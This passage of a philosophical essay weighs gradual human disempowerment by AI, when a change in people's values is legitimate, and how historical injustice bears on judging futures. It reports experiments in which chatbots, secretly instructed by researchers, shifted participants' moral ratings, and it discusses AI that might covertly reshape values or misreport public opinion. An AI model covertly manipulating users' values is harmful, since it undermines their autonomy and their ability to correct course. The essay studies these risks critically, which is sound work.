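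Jedlička thinks the scenario neglects this kind of resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence can lead to another, but no feedback that slows the process, so society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He still sees dangers, because resistance could bring serious conflict, and the mere expectation of advanced AI might disrupt society before the AI arrives. His objection is a good reason not to think the loss of influence is inevitable. But foreseeing a problem isn't always enough to stop it, since the islanders who left the market could all have foreseen its decline and each pair would still have gained by leaving.

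*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that, because the change would be gradual, people could wait until they understood it better and then respond with the help of AI. This depends on their recognising the change as a loss. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that they may not recognise a cultural loss, because culture forms the preferences they use to judge it. If AI gradually changed what people found meaningful, they might feel only that they wanted different things, and they would have no reason to protest, boycott or vote for a change. This is possible but hard to test, because people's contentment could mean either that nothing has gone wrong or that the process is complete.

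Finally, giving up control might be good. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, as the same sceptical notes point out, and well-aligned AI might make far better decisions on their behalf. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. AI might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making them less able to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Benevolent AI could disenfranchise people without dominating or incapacitating them. They would then be rich, healthy and free to live as they pleased, but would no longer decide where their civilization was going.

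If having a say matters only because it leads to better decisions, people should let AI decide once it decides better than they do. If having a say also matters for its own sake, they have a reason to keep some decisions for themselves, even if they decide less well. They would then face Nozick's problem about patterns, because a rule that people must make certain decisions would need constant enforcement against companies and governments that would rather delegate them to AI. Limiting the rule to a few decisions, such as whether to go to war or change the constitution, would make enforcement easier, but the authorities would still have to forbid some arrangements that everyone directly involved wanted.

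## Legitimate and illegitimate changes in values

If AI gradually changed what people wanted, their contentment would be weak evidence that their future was good. Suppose half of all possible futures are good, and people left to form their own opinions would approve of 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. If we learn only that a future's inhabitants approve of it, the chance that it is good rises from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. But if a drug in the water makes everyone approve of whatever they have, approval is equally likely in good and bad futures, so the chance stays at 50 per cent.

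If we judge future values by our own, we will count every later change of mind as a mistake. Many people in 1700 saw nothing wrong with slavery, and by their values its abolition was no improvement. If we judge by the later values instead, most changes will look like progress, because they produced the values we are judging by. In *Understanding value change* (2022), van de Poel separates explaining why values changed from judging whether the change was desirable. One of his examples is the contraceptive pill, which many writers credit with changing sexual morality. Someone who thought sex outside marriage was wrong would call that change a decline, and many people born since would call it progress, but each would be judging by either the earlier or the later values.

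### Three ways of coming to love jazz

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests a way around this difficulty in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts about AI and human values. Ammann proposes judging whether a change in values is legitimate by how it came about, without first deciding whether the new values are better than the old ones.

Three cases illustrate the idea. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually comes to love jazz. Elsa comes to love it because she has joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members feel the same way. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommendation system starts showing them videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, going to concerts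 and reading books about jazz.

All three end up loving the same music, so anyone who objects to Elsa's change but not to Daniel's must be objecting to how hers happened. Ammann explains the difference with two criteria. One is self-determination, or how far the person directed the change. The other is the ability to correct course, or whether the person could have slowed, stopped or redirected it while it was happening.

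Daniel does well on both. He can't yet appreciate what he is looking for, but he acts on what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, an early and indirect grasp of something's value. He can also give up at any time. Elsa may have gone freely to her first few meetings, but the cult's methods then exploited her psychology and made it much harder for her to direct what followed. Finley's case is mixed. Finley was not forced to watch anything, but did not set out to learn about jazz. The system was designed to earn a company revenue, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees and presents the account as a starting point.

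The two criteria can also conflict. A man who decides after long thought to take a pill that permanently changes his tastes has directed the change but can't correct it. A boy whose parents enrol him in jazz lessons didn't begin the change, but he can correct it if he may quit whenever he likes.

A legitimate change can also be bad. Daniel could come to despise foreigners through reading, with the same patient effort that taught him to love jazz. If only the process matters, that change is legitimate too, so a future full of legitimately acquired values could still be dreadful.

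The account still allows for moral progress. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that protected everyone's present values from all influence would avoid doing what the cult did to Elsa, but it would also stop Daniel from discovering jazz.

### Identical minds with different pasts

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person's values can be her own regardless of how she got them. The question is central to theories of personal autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy, roughly, as governing oneself by considerations that do not simply come from outside.

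Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account on which the past is irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes it as a theory of free will that later writers adopted as a model of autonomy. On Frankfurt's view, responsibility depends on how a person's desires fit together now. A man is responsible for an act if he wholeheartedly supports the desire he acts on and it fits the rest of his character. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele 2025) quotes Frankfurt as adding that "it really does not matter how he got that way".

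Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* adapts an example from Mele that challenges this view. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has come to value many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to identify the values that make Ann so productive, and brainwashers to install those values in Beth and erase her competing values. Beth then gladly stays late to review a manuscript.

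The two women's minds are now the same in the relevant respects. If only present structure matters, Beth's devotion to philosophy is as much her own as Ann's, and Elsa's love of jazz is as much her own as Daniel's. Frankfurt's view resembles a time-slice principle in this respect, since under it we must judge two people alike if they match at the moment of judgement.

We might try to fix this by requiring a person's values to fit together over her whole life, which Beth's do not. Christman (1991) replies in *Autonomy and Personal History* that manipulators could make a whole life coherent, just as they could a single set of desires. Someone they had conditioned severely enough would keep developing in the direction they chose. Tables of who has what on each day have the same limitation, since they don't show how people came to have it.

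Christman's own theory is historical. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she attended to that process. She must also have been able to reflect on the process rationally and without self-deception. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, extended the approach to values and character traits. Beth would probably have resisted the brainwashing had she known about it, and if so, she fails the test. Someone who hires a hypnotist to remove her craving for cigarettes can pass, because she chose the method.

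Mele also thinks history matters, but he requires only that it be free of certain kinds of manipulation. He doesn't require people to have acquired their values in some approved way. To explain why, he imagines a woman called Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values, and so has no past as an agent. If such a being is possible, and if she can shed any value she wants to, Mele sees no reason to deny that her values are her own. This parallels the earlier conclusion about the islands, that a wrongful origin counts against a future more plausibly than a blameless one counts in its favour.

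Mele defends a narrow condition. It excuses a person for an act if she was responsible for long-held values that ruled out even wanting to do it, manipulators suddenly reversed those values without her consent, and she then either couldn't refrain or could refrain only by drawing on the implanted values. This applies to a kind woman who wakes up with the values of a killer, but not to Finley or to a population whose values a recommendation system shifts slightly every year for a century.

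Cyr objects to making responsibility depend on history in this way. Everyone's initial character is a matter of luck, so if anyone is ever responsible for anything, people must sometimes be responsible for acts that come from a character they did nothing to create. Beth is now in much the same position, so she can be responsible too. But she has less control over her new character than Ann has over hers, so Cyr concludes that Beth is less responsible. On this view, the difference between the two women can shrink, because Beth's new values become more fully hers if she spends the next twenty years examining them and deciding which to keep.

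This is a plausible account of Beth, but it doesn't excuse the dean, who would have wronged her even if she were fully responsible for everything she did after the brainwashing. The theory also has an uncomfortable consequence for long futures. If people can gradually make implanted values their own, a regime that brainwashed one generation could cite the sincere, well-considered support of the tenth. That support would count only if the later generations had been free to reject what they inherited.

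It matters how people keep their values as well as how they got them. *Beyond History* takes up Mele's point that a fully autonomous person must also be autonomous in continuing to hold an attitude, and argues that philosophers have neglected this requirement. Suppose Daniel learns to love jazz entirely by his own efforts, then takes a medicine that happens to make him incapable of losing interest in it. Nothing went wrong when he acquired the value, but he can no longer correct it.

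The dispute also affects the welfare figures we have used to compare futures. Suppose that living by one's own values is part of living well. If Frankfurt is right, Ann and Beth are equal in this respect. If Christman is right, they may be unequal even though their minds match. Even someone who only adds up welfare will then need to know about their pasts to assign the figures.

### Children

Ammann names parenting and education as areas where the account needs testing. A young child can't direct her own upbringing or leave it, so on a strict reading of the two criteria, all her first values are illegitimate. But nobody could do without such values. Copp (2007) points out in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* that we might not have any values if society, family and friends had not shaped them.

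The problem is larger for a whole society than for one person. Van de Poel reports political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that people form their values mainly before adulthood and change them little afterwards. If so, societies change their values largely because one generation replaces another. Van de Poel also cites evidence that adults' values can shift, for instance after migration or a financial crisis. Still, over ten thousand years, much of the change might come from children growing up with different values from their parents, without anyone changing their mind as Daniel did.

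A natural fix is to ask what children are able to do after their upbringing. By this test, a school can legitimately teach them to love jazz if it also teaches them to question their teachers and lets them hear other music. We can check whether people have these abilities without knowing any history, just as we can check whether they have the power to revise their constitution.

That repair is incomplete, though. Mele describes a kind little boy called Mickey. Manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a little rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. If we add that he can reflect as well as he could before, the change passes the proposed test. Yet it seems unfair to blame him, and the manipulators plainly did something objectionable.

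The philosopher Michael McKenna answers that small children's first values are "just dumb luck" wherever they come from, so the manipulation makes no difference to whether Mickey is responsible. Mele replies that Mickey had already begun to shape his values by noticing what followed from his behaviour and adjusting it. That modest control is a reason to treat even young children as participants in their own upbringing. It also suggests that teachers, whatever values they teach, may influence children through experiences the children can respond to, but may not simply overwrite the values the children form.

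A society's values can also change without any individual's values changing. Van de Poel discusses female genital cutting, which remains widespread in some countries even though surveys find little support for it. People may conform because each wrongly believes that the others approve. An AI system that misreported public opinion could exploit this to change what a society treats as valuable without changing anyone's own values. Ammann's two criteria would not cover this case because they concern changes within a person.

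### Changes that people endorse only afterwards

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences, such as becoming a parent, that may change what a person cares about in ways she can't appreciate in advance. Marcela Herdova argues from Paul's work that nobody can rationally choose a major change of values for the reasons that would justify it, and that such changes are therefore like manipulation in the relevant respects. Cyr largely accepts the comparison. He thinks a wicked man who suddenly converts to a religion and does a good deed deserves some credit for it, but less than someone who built up a good character over years.

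Callard's idea of proleptic reasons partly answers Herdova. Daniel can't yet appreciate what makes jazz worth loving, but he has some idea that there is something to appreciate, and that idea improves as he listens. A sudden conversion has no such stages. Yet many people who changed suddenly are glad they did, and it would be harsh to call them all victims.

Being glad afterwards can't be enough, because Elsa is glad too. Approval given beforehand is better evidence. A man with an addiction might enter a clinic that locks its doors for thirty days, knowing that he will beg to leave on the third. He can't correct course during the month, but he knowingly gave up that ability. A reader put a similar objection to Ammann, comparing such changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. The reader suggested that a change could be acceptable if the person would endorse it both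 now and after learning and reflecting more. Ammann saw the appeal of the example but doubted that there is always a single better-informed self to consult, or that we could know what it would accept. The clinic example avoids that doubt because it relies on the patient's actual consent.

### A button that would make everyone peaceful

Ammann admits that insisting on legitimacy means missing some good changes. If a button could turn everyone in the world against war, Ammann says pressing it would be illegitimate unless the button somehow included a process that let everyone involved back out.

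The legitimate version of the button, which lets people back out, might be more dangerous than either pressing the original or pressing neither. If 1 per cent of people refused, they would probably include many who wanted to start wars, and the other 99 per cent would now be unwilling to fight them.

Ammann's main reason for refusing is that we may not be able to give up on legitimacy without risking much worse outcomes. This is a strong practical reason, because anyone able to rewrite everybody's attitude to war could rewrite their other attitudes too. But it is an instrumental reason, and the danger disappears if we stipulate that the button works once, changes nothing else and then destroys itself. The remaining objection is that someone changed billions of people without asking them, including people who would never have started a war but wanted to be able to resist one.

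How much that complaint matters depends on what it is weighed against. If pressing the button would prevent a war that would kill a hundred million people, many would press it and accept that they owed an apology. Those who refused could treat their objection as a constraint on how they may act, and still think the peaceful future no worse for having come about that way.

### Who sets the standard of legitimacy

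Theories of autonomy face a well-known regress. If Ann's desire to work is her own because she wants to have that desire, we can ask what makes the second desire her own. Appealing to a third desire raises the same question. Christman stops the regress by looking at how the desire developed, but his test relies on Ann's judgement of that process, and manipulators might have shaped her judgement too.

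Ammann's account faces a similar regress, because standards of legitimacy are also values that can change. Suppose Elsa's cult takes over a country. After two generations, its citizens believe that choosing one's own values is a form of vanity, and that people should acquire them by surrendering to a teacher. By their standard, Elsa's change was legitimate and Daniel's was suspect. If we accept that standard, we can no longer object to the change in the country's values. If we insist on our own, we are again using our present values to judge the future, which the procedural account was supposed to avoid.

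One possible test of a standard is whether people could come to accept it through the process it recommends. This test excludes only standards that undermine themselves. Self-determination passes, since people can freely decide that free decisions matter, but surrender also passes, since people can come to accept it by surrendering to a teacher who recommends it.

So a procedural account has to rest on some commitment about how people ought to form their values, and somebody can always reject that commitment. But such an account is still better than judging the future by everything we now believe. Someone who wants only to protect people's ability to direct and correct their own changes can stay neutral about sexual morality, religion and jazz. Ammann expects people to disagree about the details of the standard and to settle them by argument. That seems right, although people in the cult's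 country would notice that it favours societies in which people argue.

### Experiments on conversations with AI

Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether talking to a chatbot can change people's moral judgements or priorities. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) reported a study of 53 people in Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5, and for strictness if it was below 5.

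When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards, and was 6.81 when 47 of the participants returned 14 to 16 days later. Among the 26 people it had also pushed towards strictness, the average for those scenarios rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them.

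These shifts are large for such short conversations, but the design has a weakness. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. The neutral scenarios alone can't rule out this drift as the explanation, because their average rating began near the middle, at about 5.5, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that excluded it. The inference about awareness is also indirect, since someone can realise that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

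In the second experiment, published in September as *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) told chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when their partner prefers to stay. Before writing about the second of three dilemmas, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. All participants completed a questionnaire about their values after each dilemma.

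After talking with a chatbot, people gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale derived from six-point ratings. Most of the shift came from values such as ambition and success, and people did not report caring much less about others. The difference had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with AI. The session typically took less than half an hour, so the effect faded within minutes. How much people liked their chatbot did not predict how far they shifted.

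The two studies are compatible. The April chatbot argued about particular acts, and participants later rated the same acts, so they may partly have repeated answers they remembered. The September study measured general priorities after a new dilemma. Someone can think worse of one manager's favouritism for two weeks without changing how much they value fairness. The results are good evidence that a chatbot can change particular moral verdicts for at least a fortnight, but much weaker evidence that it can change what people fundamentally care about. Neither study followed people through years of daily use, which is what matters for a society's future.

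In Ammann's terms, the persuasive chatbot is worse than Finley's recommendation system because the chatbot's aim was hidden, and people can't easily correct an influence they don't know about. The September chatbots are harder to classify. Nobody intended the shift in priorities, and the participants kept control of the advice they wrote, but while writing it they had no way of knowing that the conversation was causing the shift.

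### Telling distorted values from developed ones

Experiments with hidden instructions can't show how often AI changes people's values in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* looked for such changes in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025, using language models to classify the conversations. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 showed severe potential for distorted value judgements, with users systematically handing their moral judgement to the AI. The study could not confirm that any user's values had actually been distorted.

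A conversation counted as a confirmed case only if it contained evidence that the user had adopted a moral view from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. The classification guide also lists signs that a change was genuine development: the user pushed back, felt clarity or relief, reached a view that fitted their deeper commitments, and said something like "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me".

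These are sensible signs for most conversations, and some of them reflect Ammann's criteria, since a user who pushes back is helping to direct the change. But a test that relies on regret will miss the most successful manipulation. Elsa feels clarity and relief, not regret, and would say that she had decided for herself. The researchers acknowledge that people can lose themselves without noticing, and that users who do have regrets may never return to say so. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore very weak evidence of how many there were. It is also a little worrying that, in a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave higher ratings when the potential for distortion was moderate or severe.

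A better test might be to tell people how they came to hold a view and see whether they keep it. The philosopher Robert Young proposed a similar account of autonomy, in which a desire is our own if, once we understand how we acquired it, we can still identify with it or free ourselves of it. Christman objects that conditioning could be strong enough for the view to survive this disclosure. That is unlikely after one short conversation with a chatbot, so researchers could use the test in experiments like the April one. It is much more likely after a childhood in Elsa's cult, or in a civilization where AI had taught everyone for generations. People raised in either might learn the whole truth about their upbringing and feel only gratitude.

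## Good futures that began in wrongdoing

Nearly everyone alive today is in a milder version of that position. We live with borders, laws and property rights that grew out of conquest, theft and slavery, and many of us know this and are still glad to have them. In New Zealand, for example, the British Crown acquired most of the South Island from Ngāi Tahu, the Māori tribe who lived there. *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron, 2004) reports that the Crown paid just over £14,750 for 34 million acres, about a tenth of an old penny per acre, and left the tribe with 35,000 acres. A tribunal later found that the Crown had acted unconscionably and repeatedly broken its treaty with the Māori.

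If a future is acceptable only when every step towards it was just, then no future still open to us is acceptable, because all of them share a past that includes injustice. Such a principle can't help anyone choose between them. A view that subtracts some value for each wrong can still rank these futures, since past wrongs lower them all equally. But someone who holds the stricter principle has to show either that people can repair old wrongs or that old wrongs eventually stop counting against a future.

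### Nozick's principle of rectification

Nozick relied on repairing past injustice. His third principle uses the best estimate of what people would hold if the injustice had not happened. If actual holdings don't match any of the distributions this estimate allows, people must bring about one of those distributions.

Nozick left open most of the details of how to rectify past injustice. In *Distributive Justice* he asked how far back we must go in "wiping clean the historical slate of injustices", what wrongdoers and people who merely benefited owe the victims, and whether the answers change when only descendants are left. He also asked what victims may do to put things right themselves, including when the wrongdoer acted through a government.

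He asks whether we should compare the victims' actual position with how they would have fared without the injustice, or with how they would have fared if they had been promptly compensated. Suppose a man steals a farm worth 100 coins, and a year later a flood destroys it. Without the theft, the owner would have lost the farm to the flood and would now have nothing. With prompt compensation, she would have 100 coins. So the thief owes her nothing on the first comparison and 100 coins on the second.

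The first comparison also has a strange result for the neighbour who stole a bicycle the day before its owner meant to give it to him. Two days later he has what he would have had if he had waited, so by this comparison there is nothing to rectify. He would keep the bicycle because of a gift the owner never made.

Jeremy Waldron raised further problems in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), which Pomona College's *Who Owes What?* (2021) summarises. If a slaveholder had paid an enslaved man wages, the man might have built a fortune or lost everything in a bad investment, and we can't know which. Assuming that he would have chosen sensibly, or averaging the possibilities, doesn't solve the problem, because on Nozick's theory what people are entitled to depends on what they actually choose. *Who Owes What?* gives the example that I don't owe you a fee for singing me to sleep just because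 I would gladly have paid one.

It is also unclear which injustices to imagine away. Suppose settlers took a valley from one tribe, which had taken it from another a century earlier. If we imagine away only the settlers' theft, the tribe they took it from should have the valley. If we imagine away both thefts, the earlier tribe should have it. If we imagine away every injustice since people first lived there, we have no idea who should have it.

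### The rough rule for repair

Nozick knew that societies would often lack the information needed to apply his principle. Late in the seventh chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he suggested that some patterned principles might serve as rules of thumb for approximating that principle's results. His example assumes that victims of injustice generally do worse than they otherwise would, and that people in the worst-off group are the most likely to be victims of the most serious injustices, or descendants of victims. A society could then roughly correct for past injustices by making its worst-off group as well off as possible.

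That is essentially the Rawlsian principle Nozick had been arguing against. It is an end-state rule, because a government can apply it without knowing any history. So someone can hold a thoroughly historical theory of justice and still want the state to follow an end-state rule. The utilitarian argument mentioned earlier does the reverse, deriving historical rules from an end-state theory.

Nozick and Rawls would still give different reasons for the policy, and they would disagree about what counts as a mistake in it. Suppose that 80 of the 100 poorest families in a country descend from the victims of an old land theft, and the other 20 descend from the thieves, whose heirs gambled the money away. If the state pays all 100 families equally, then by Nozick's standard it wrongly gives a fifth of the money to the thieves' descendants and nothing to victims' descendants who have prospered. By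 Rawls's standard, neither is a mistake. Nozick would also end the payments once they had made up for past wrongs, since he thought rectification might require a more extensive state "in the short run".

Nozick admitted that this particular rule might be implausible, and said that each society should ask which workable rule best fits its own history. He also conceded that until somebody works out what rectification requires in a particular society, nobody can use his theory to condemn any scheme of transfer payments there, unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify the scheme. Colin Farrelly, whom *The Problem Stated* quotes, concludes that a minimal state is justified only after people have rectified all past injustices, and asks what society could claim to have done so. Nozick thought it would go too far "to introduce socialism as the punishment for our sins", but he didn't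 explain how far rectification should go.

The rough rule is most useful when records are poor, but its second assumption weakens with time. After enough generations of intermarriage, nearly everyone descends from both thieves and victims, so a family's poverty is no longer evidence about which side its ancestors were on. A historical theorist judging a society thousands of years old would therefore lack both good records and a reliable rule to use in their place.

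### Descendants who would not otherwise exist

Even with perfect records, it is hard to say what would compensate the descendants of victims. Sher (2005), in *Transgenerational Compensation*, notes the common belief that compensating someone for a wrong means making him as well off as he would have been without it. Meyer, in *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution*, considers Robert, a descendant of people whom slave traders kidnapped in Africa and took to America. Robert would almost certainly never have been born without the kidnapping, so we can't make him as well off as he would have been without it.

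Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, sets out the resulting argument against redress:

1. People have a claim to redress for a wrong only if it injured them.
2. An event can't injure someone who would not have existed without it.
3. Nobody alive today would have existed without the great historical injustices.
4. So nobody alive today has a claim to redress for them.

One response measures harm against a fixed standard. Meyer proposes that slavery harmed Robert if it caused his life to fall below some threshold of well-being, whether or not he could have had a better life. Lambrecht objects that this excludes too many people. Many descendants of Jews who fled pogroms now live comfortably in North America, so they would have no claim. Nor would most victims of bicycle theft, since few fall below the threshold for a minimally good life.

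Another of Meyer's responses concerns the failure to pay compensation. Suppose thieves rob a couple, never repay them, and the couple later have a daughter, Clara. If the thieves had repaid her parents soon after her conception, Clara would still have existed and grown up richer. Their failure to pay therefore harmed her in the ordinary sense. If they never repay Clara either, her children can make the same complaint. This avoids the second premise, but Clara's claim is now for the part of the payment that would have benefited her, which may be much less than her parents lost.

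Lambrecht rejects the first premise and bases claims on the wrong itself. In an example from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, a man sneaks into a stranger's house while the owner is away, sleeps in the bed and leaves no trace. He has wronged the owner without making the owner worse off. Such a claim requires no comparison with a world in which the claimant was never born. But it does require that an act can wrong people born generations later, whereas the homeowner was alive at the time.

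David Heyd, in work that *Legacies of Historical Injustice* introduces, denies that appealing to groups avoids the problem. If he is right, we can't avoid it by saying that a tribe lost the land and that the same tribe still exists. Waldron adds that Māori tribes have changed greatly in character since the nineteenth century, and that they now hardly affect the lives of many descendants of their members.

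### How claims might fade

George Sher argued in *Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights* (1981) that claims to compensation weaken over the generations. What a victim's great-grandchildren would have had without the wrong depends partly on how hard they and their parents would have worked and how much they would have saved. People don't normally earn anything by efforts they would have made in a different history. The descendants' actual position also depends increasingly on choices the family has made since the wrong. Meyer accepts that claims are likely to weaken because of these later choices.

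To see how quickly this could happen, suppose that 70 per cent of a claim survives each generation. The figure is invented. About half the claim would be left after two generations, and after ten there would be

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028,

or about 3 per cent. If someone stole a field under Ramses II, some 130 generations ago, less than a billionth of a billionth of the claim would remain. A historical theorist could then answer the worry about consulting Egyptologists, at least where compensation is concerned.

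Sher's argument does not imply, however, that the claim fades at a constant rate. If a government bars the victims' children from attending school and owning land, little of their poverty results from their own choices, and the claim may hardly fade at all.

Interest could also outweigh the fading. At 2 per cent a year, stolen wealth would have multiplied by about 1.64 in a generation of 25 years. If 70 per cent of the claim survived each generation, the amount due would grow by about 15 per cent per generation and reach four times the original sum after ten. Sher's reasoning gives some grounds for refusing full interest, because the victim's family would have gained all that growth only by saving for 250 years. But if the thief's heirs did save for that long, it seems odd that they should keep everything they made from stolen money.

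The idea that claims fade over time also leaves a gap in Nozick's theory. It explains how the victims' heirs could lose their right to a field, but not how the people now farming it could acquire that right, since the thief had none to pass on.

### When circumstances change

Waldron's argument is about the people who hold a resource. He imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own waterhole. While there is enough water for everyone, each group may keep the others away from its own. Then a drought dries up every waterhole in the east except one. Its owners acquired it without wrongdoing, but they must now share it with their neighbours.

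Next, suppose that before the drought, one group had unjustly forced its way into another's waterhole out of greed. When the drought comes, the invaders' own waterhole dries up and the one they invaded is the last in the east. They are now entitled to drink there, as any other neighbours would be. Waldron says that changed circumstances have superseded the injustice. The invaders still did wrong when they arrived and may owe compensation for it, but their presence is no longer an injustice that anyone should end, even if removing them would be easy.

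Waldron, a descendant of settlers, first applied this to New Zealand. Its population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, most people live in cities, and farming has transformed the land. He does not believe justice could require the same division of resources now as it did then, so he rejects demands that stolen land simply be returned to its former owners.

In a third version of the story, the invaders could have walked from home to a waterhole in the west, but it is too far from where they are now. Perhaps the adults deserve no help, but their small children, who have done nothing wrong, would die on the journey. So wrongdoers can help create the circumstances that supersede their own wrong.

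Waldron's argument is convincing when the alternative is death from thirst, but few holders of stolen land are in that position. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron shows only that unjustly produced distributions may become just in limited circumstances. Meyer points out that the need in the drought example is extreme and beyond anyone's control, and doubts that real cases fully meet those conditions. A right to share is also much less than ownership. Waldron allows that the stranded invaders may have to leave once they can safely move elsewhere.

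His second argument doesn't depend on emergencies. As Meyer explains it, a right to land matters largely because people build their lives around the land. After several generations elsewhere, the former owners' descendants may no longer do so. This argument works well for people who are no longer attached to the land, but badly for communities that still regard it as central to who they are.

Both arguments give present circumstances a larger role than Nozick's rough rule, under which poverty is only evidence of who suffered in the past. In the drought, people's present needs change what they are entitled to.

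### Rewarding those who hold out

The obvious objection is that supersession rewards injustice if the wrongdoers can hold on for long enough. Waldron discusses this objection in relation to Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, whose establishment he considers undeniably unjust. Some settlers hope that the settlements will become more legitimate with time, and many of their opponents fear that they will.

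Waldron answers that the passage of time alone does not supersede an injustice, and that changing circumstances may make one worse. If a seizure of land is unjust now, people should stop or reverse it now. The possibility that it will one day lead to a just situation is no reason at all to leave it alone. Waldron compares rejecting the idea of supersession in order to discourage future seizures with hanging an innocent man to deter worse crimes. In the drought example, it would mean denying water to people who are entitled to it in order to deter others.

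This is a good reason not to turn the children away, but it doesn't show that the incentive is harmless. Caleb Harrison's distinction between restitution and reparation in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* would reduce the incentive. Restitution means returning the thing itself, whereas reparation means making up for the wrong in another way, such as payment or apology. Harrison argues that changed circumstances may defeat a claim to restitution without defeating one to reparation. If the invaders took water worth 10 coins a year for 40 years before the drought, they could keep drinking and still owe 400 coins.

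People who seize land for profit would then gain less by holding out, although the bill might not arrive until after they die. Founders with a grand plan are harder to deter because they may want only a society that lasts, not profit. If later generations keep that society and pay the bill, the founders will have gotten what they wanted.

### Citizens who endorse an unjust founding

In the test of the forgotten seizure, the islanders knew nothing about their origins. Suppose instead that, three centuries after the seizure, a diver finds the founders' diaries. The islanders learn that a few dozen founders imposed the constitution and kept the ports, which the founders' heirs still own. The islanders are free to choose any other constitution, but after a year of open debate, 96 per cent vote to keep the one they have.

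The vote gives the constitution a kind of support it never had from the founding generation, so the islanders can now defend its authority without mentioning the founders. But they can't consent on behalf of the people whom the founders wronged. If a thief stole a watch from a woman's grandfather, she can let the thief's grandson keep it, because she has inherited the claim to it, but she can't forgive the theft on her grandfather's behalf. Similarly, each islander can give up a personal claim to the ports, but the 96 per cent can't give up the claims of the other 4 per cent.

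The views discussed here would require different things of the islanders.

| View | What the islanders should do |
|---|---|
| End-state | Keep the constitution if they can find no better one, and divide the ports however works best now |
| Strict historical, with no repair | Nothing they do could make their society acceptable |
| Nozick's rectification | Restore the holdings that people would have had without the seizure |
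| Nozick's rough rule | Raise the worst-off, if they are likely to be descendants of those who lost most |
| Sher's fading claims | Pay little: about 1.4 per cent of the original claim after twelve generations, at the invented rate |
| Waldron's supersession | Share the ports according to present circumstances, and acknowledge the original wrong |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ralf Bader's proposal to extend Nozick's principle from holdings to political institutions. Bader thinks people should replace institutions that arose through violations of rights with those that would have arisen justly, which he takes to be minimal states. Suppose the islanders could discover that, without the seizure, their ancestors would have agreed on a different constitution. On a simple reading of the proposal, they should adopt it, which is hard to accept when almost all of them prefer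 the one they have and nobody ever chose the other. A more reasonable version would treat their free vote as a just step that can replace the missing agreement.

On the simple historical view, the seizure made the future 3 points worse, and we have to decide whether the vote restores those points. If it does, people planning a seizure could expect to cancel the wrong by governing well and waiting for their subjects' descendants to approve. Those descendants would have grown up in the founders' schools, and most would owe their existence to the seizure. More plausibly, the vote makes the constitution legitimate from then on but does not restore the 3 points. The islanders would then live in a slightly worse future than the agreed one, through no fault of their own and with no way to change it.

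The islanders could still do something for the victims. Meyer argues that some duties survive the people to whom we owe them, including a duty to see that the dead have the reputation they deserve. After reading the diaries, the islanders should correct their histories and commemorate the people whom the founders wronged. This duty doesn't depend on whether anyone alive has suffered a loss, so the problem about Robert doesn't arise. Meyer also thinks that a state can owe compensation for what it did in past generations, and that its present citizens may have a duty to support the payments. But if everyone on the islands now descends from the founders' victims, the state would be taxing the victims' descendants to compensate those same descendants.

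## Judging a society's means of change when its destination is unknown

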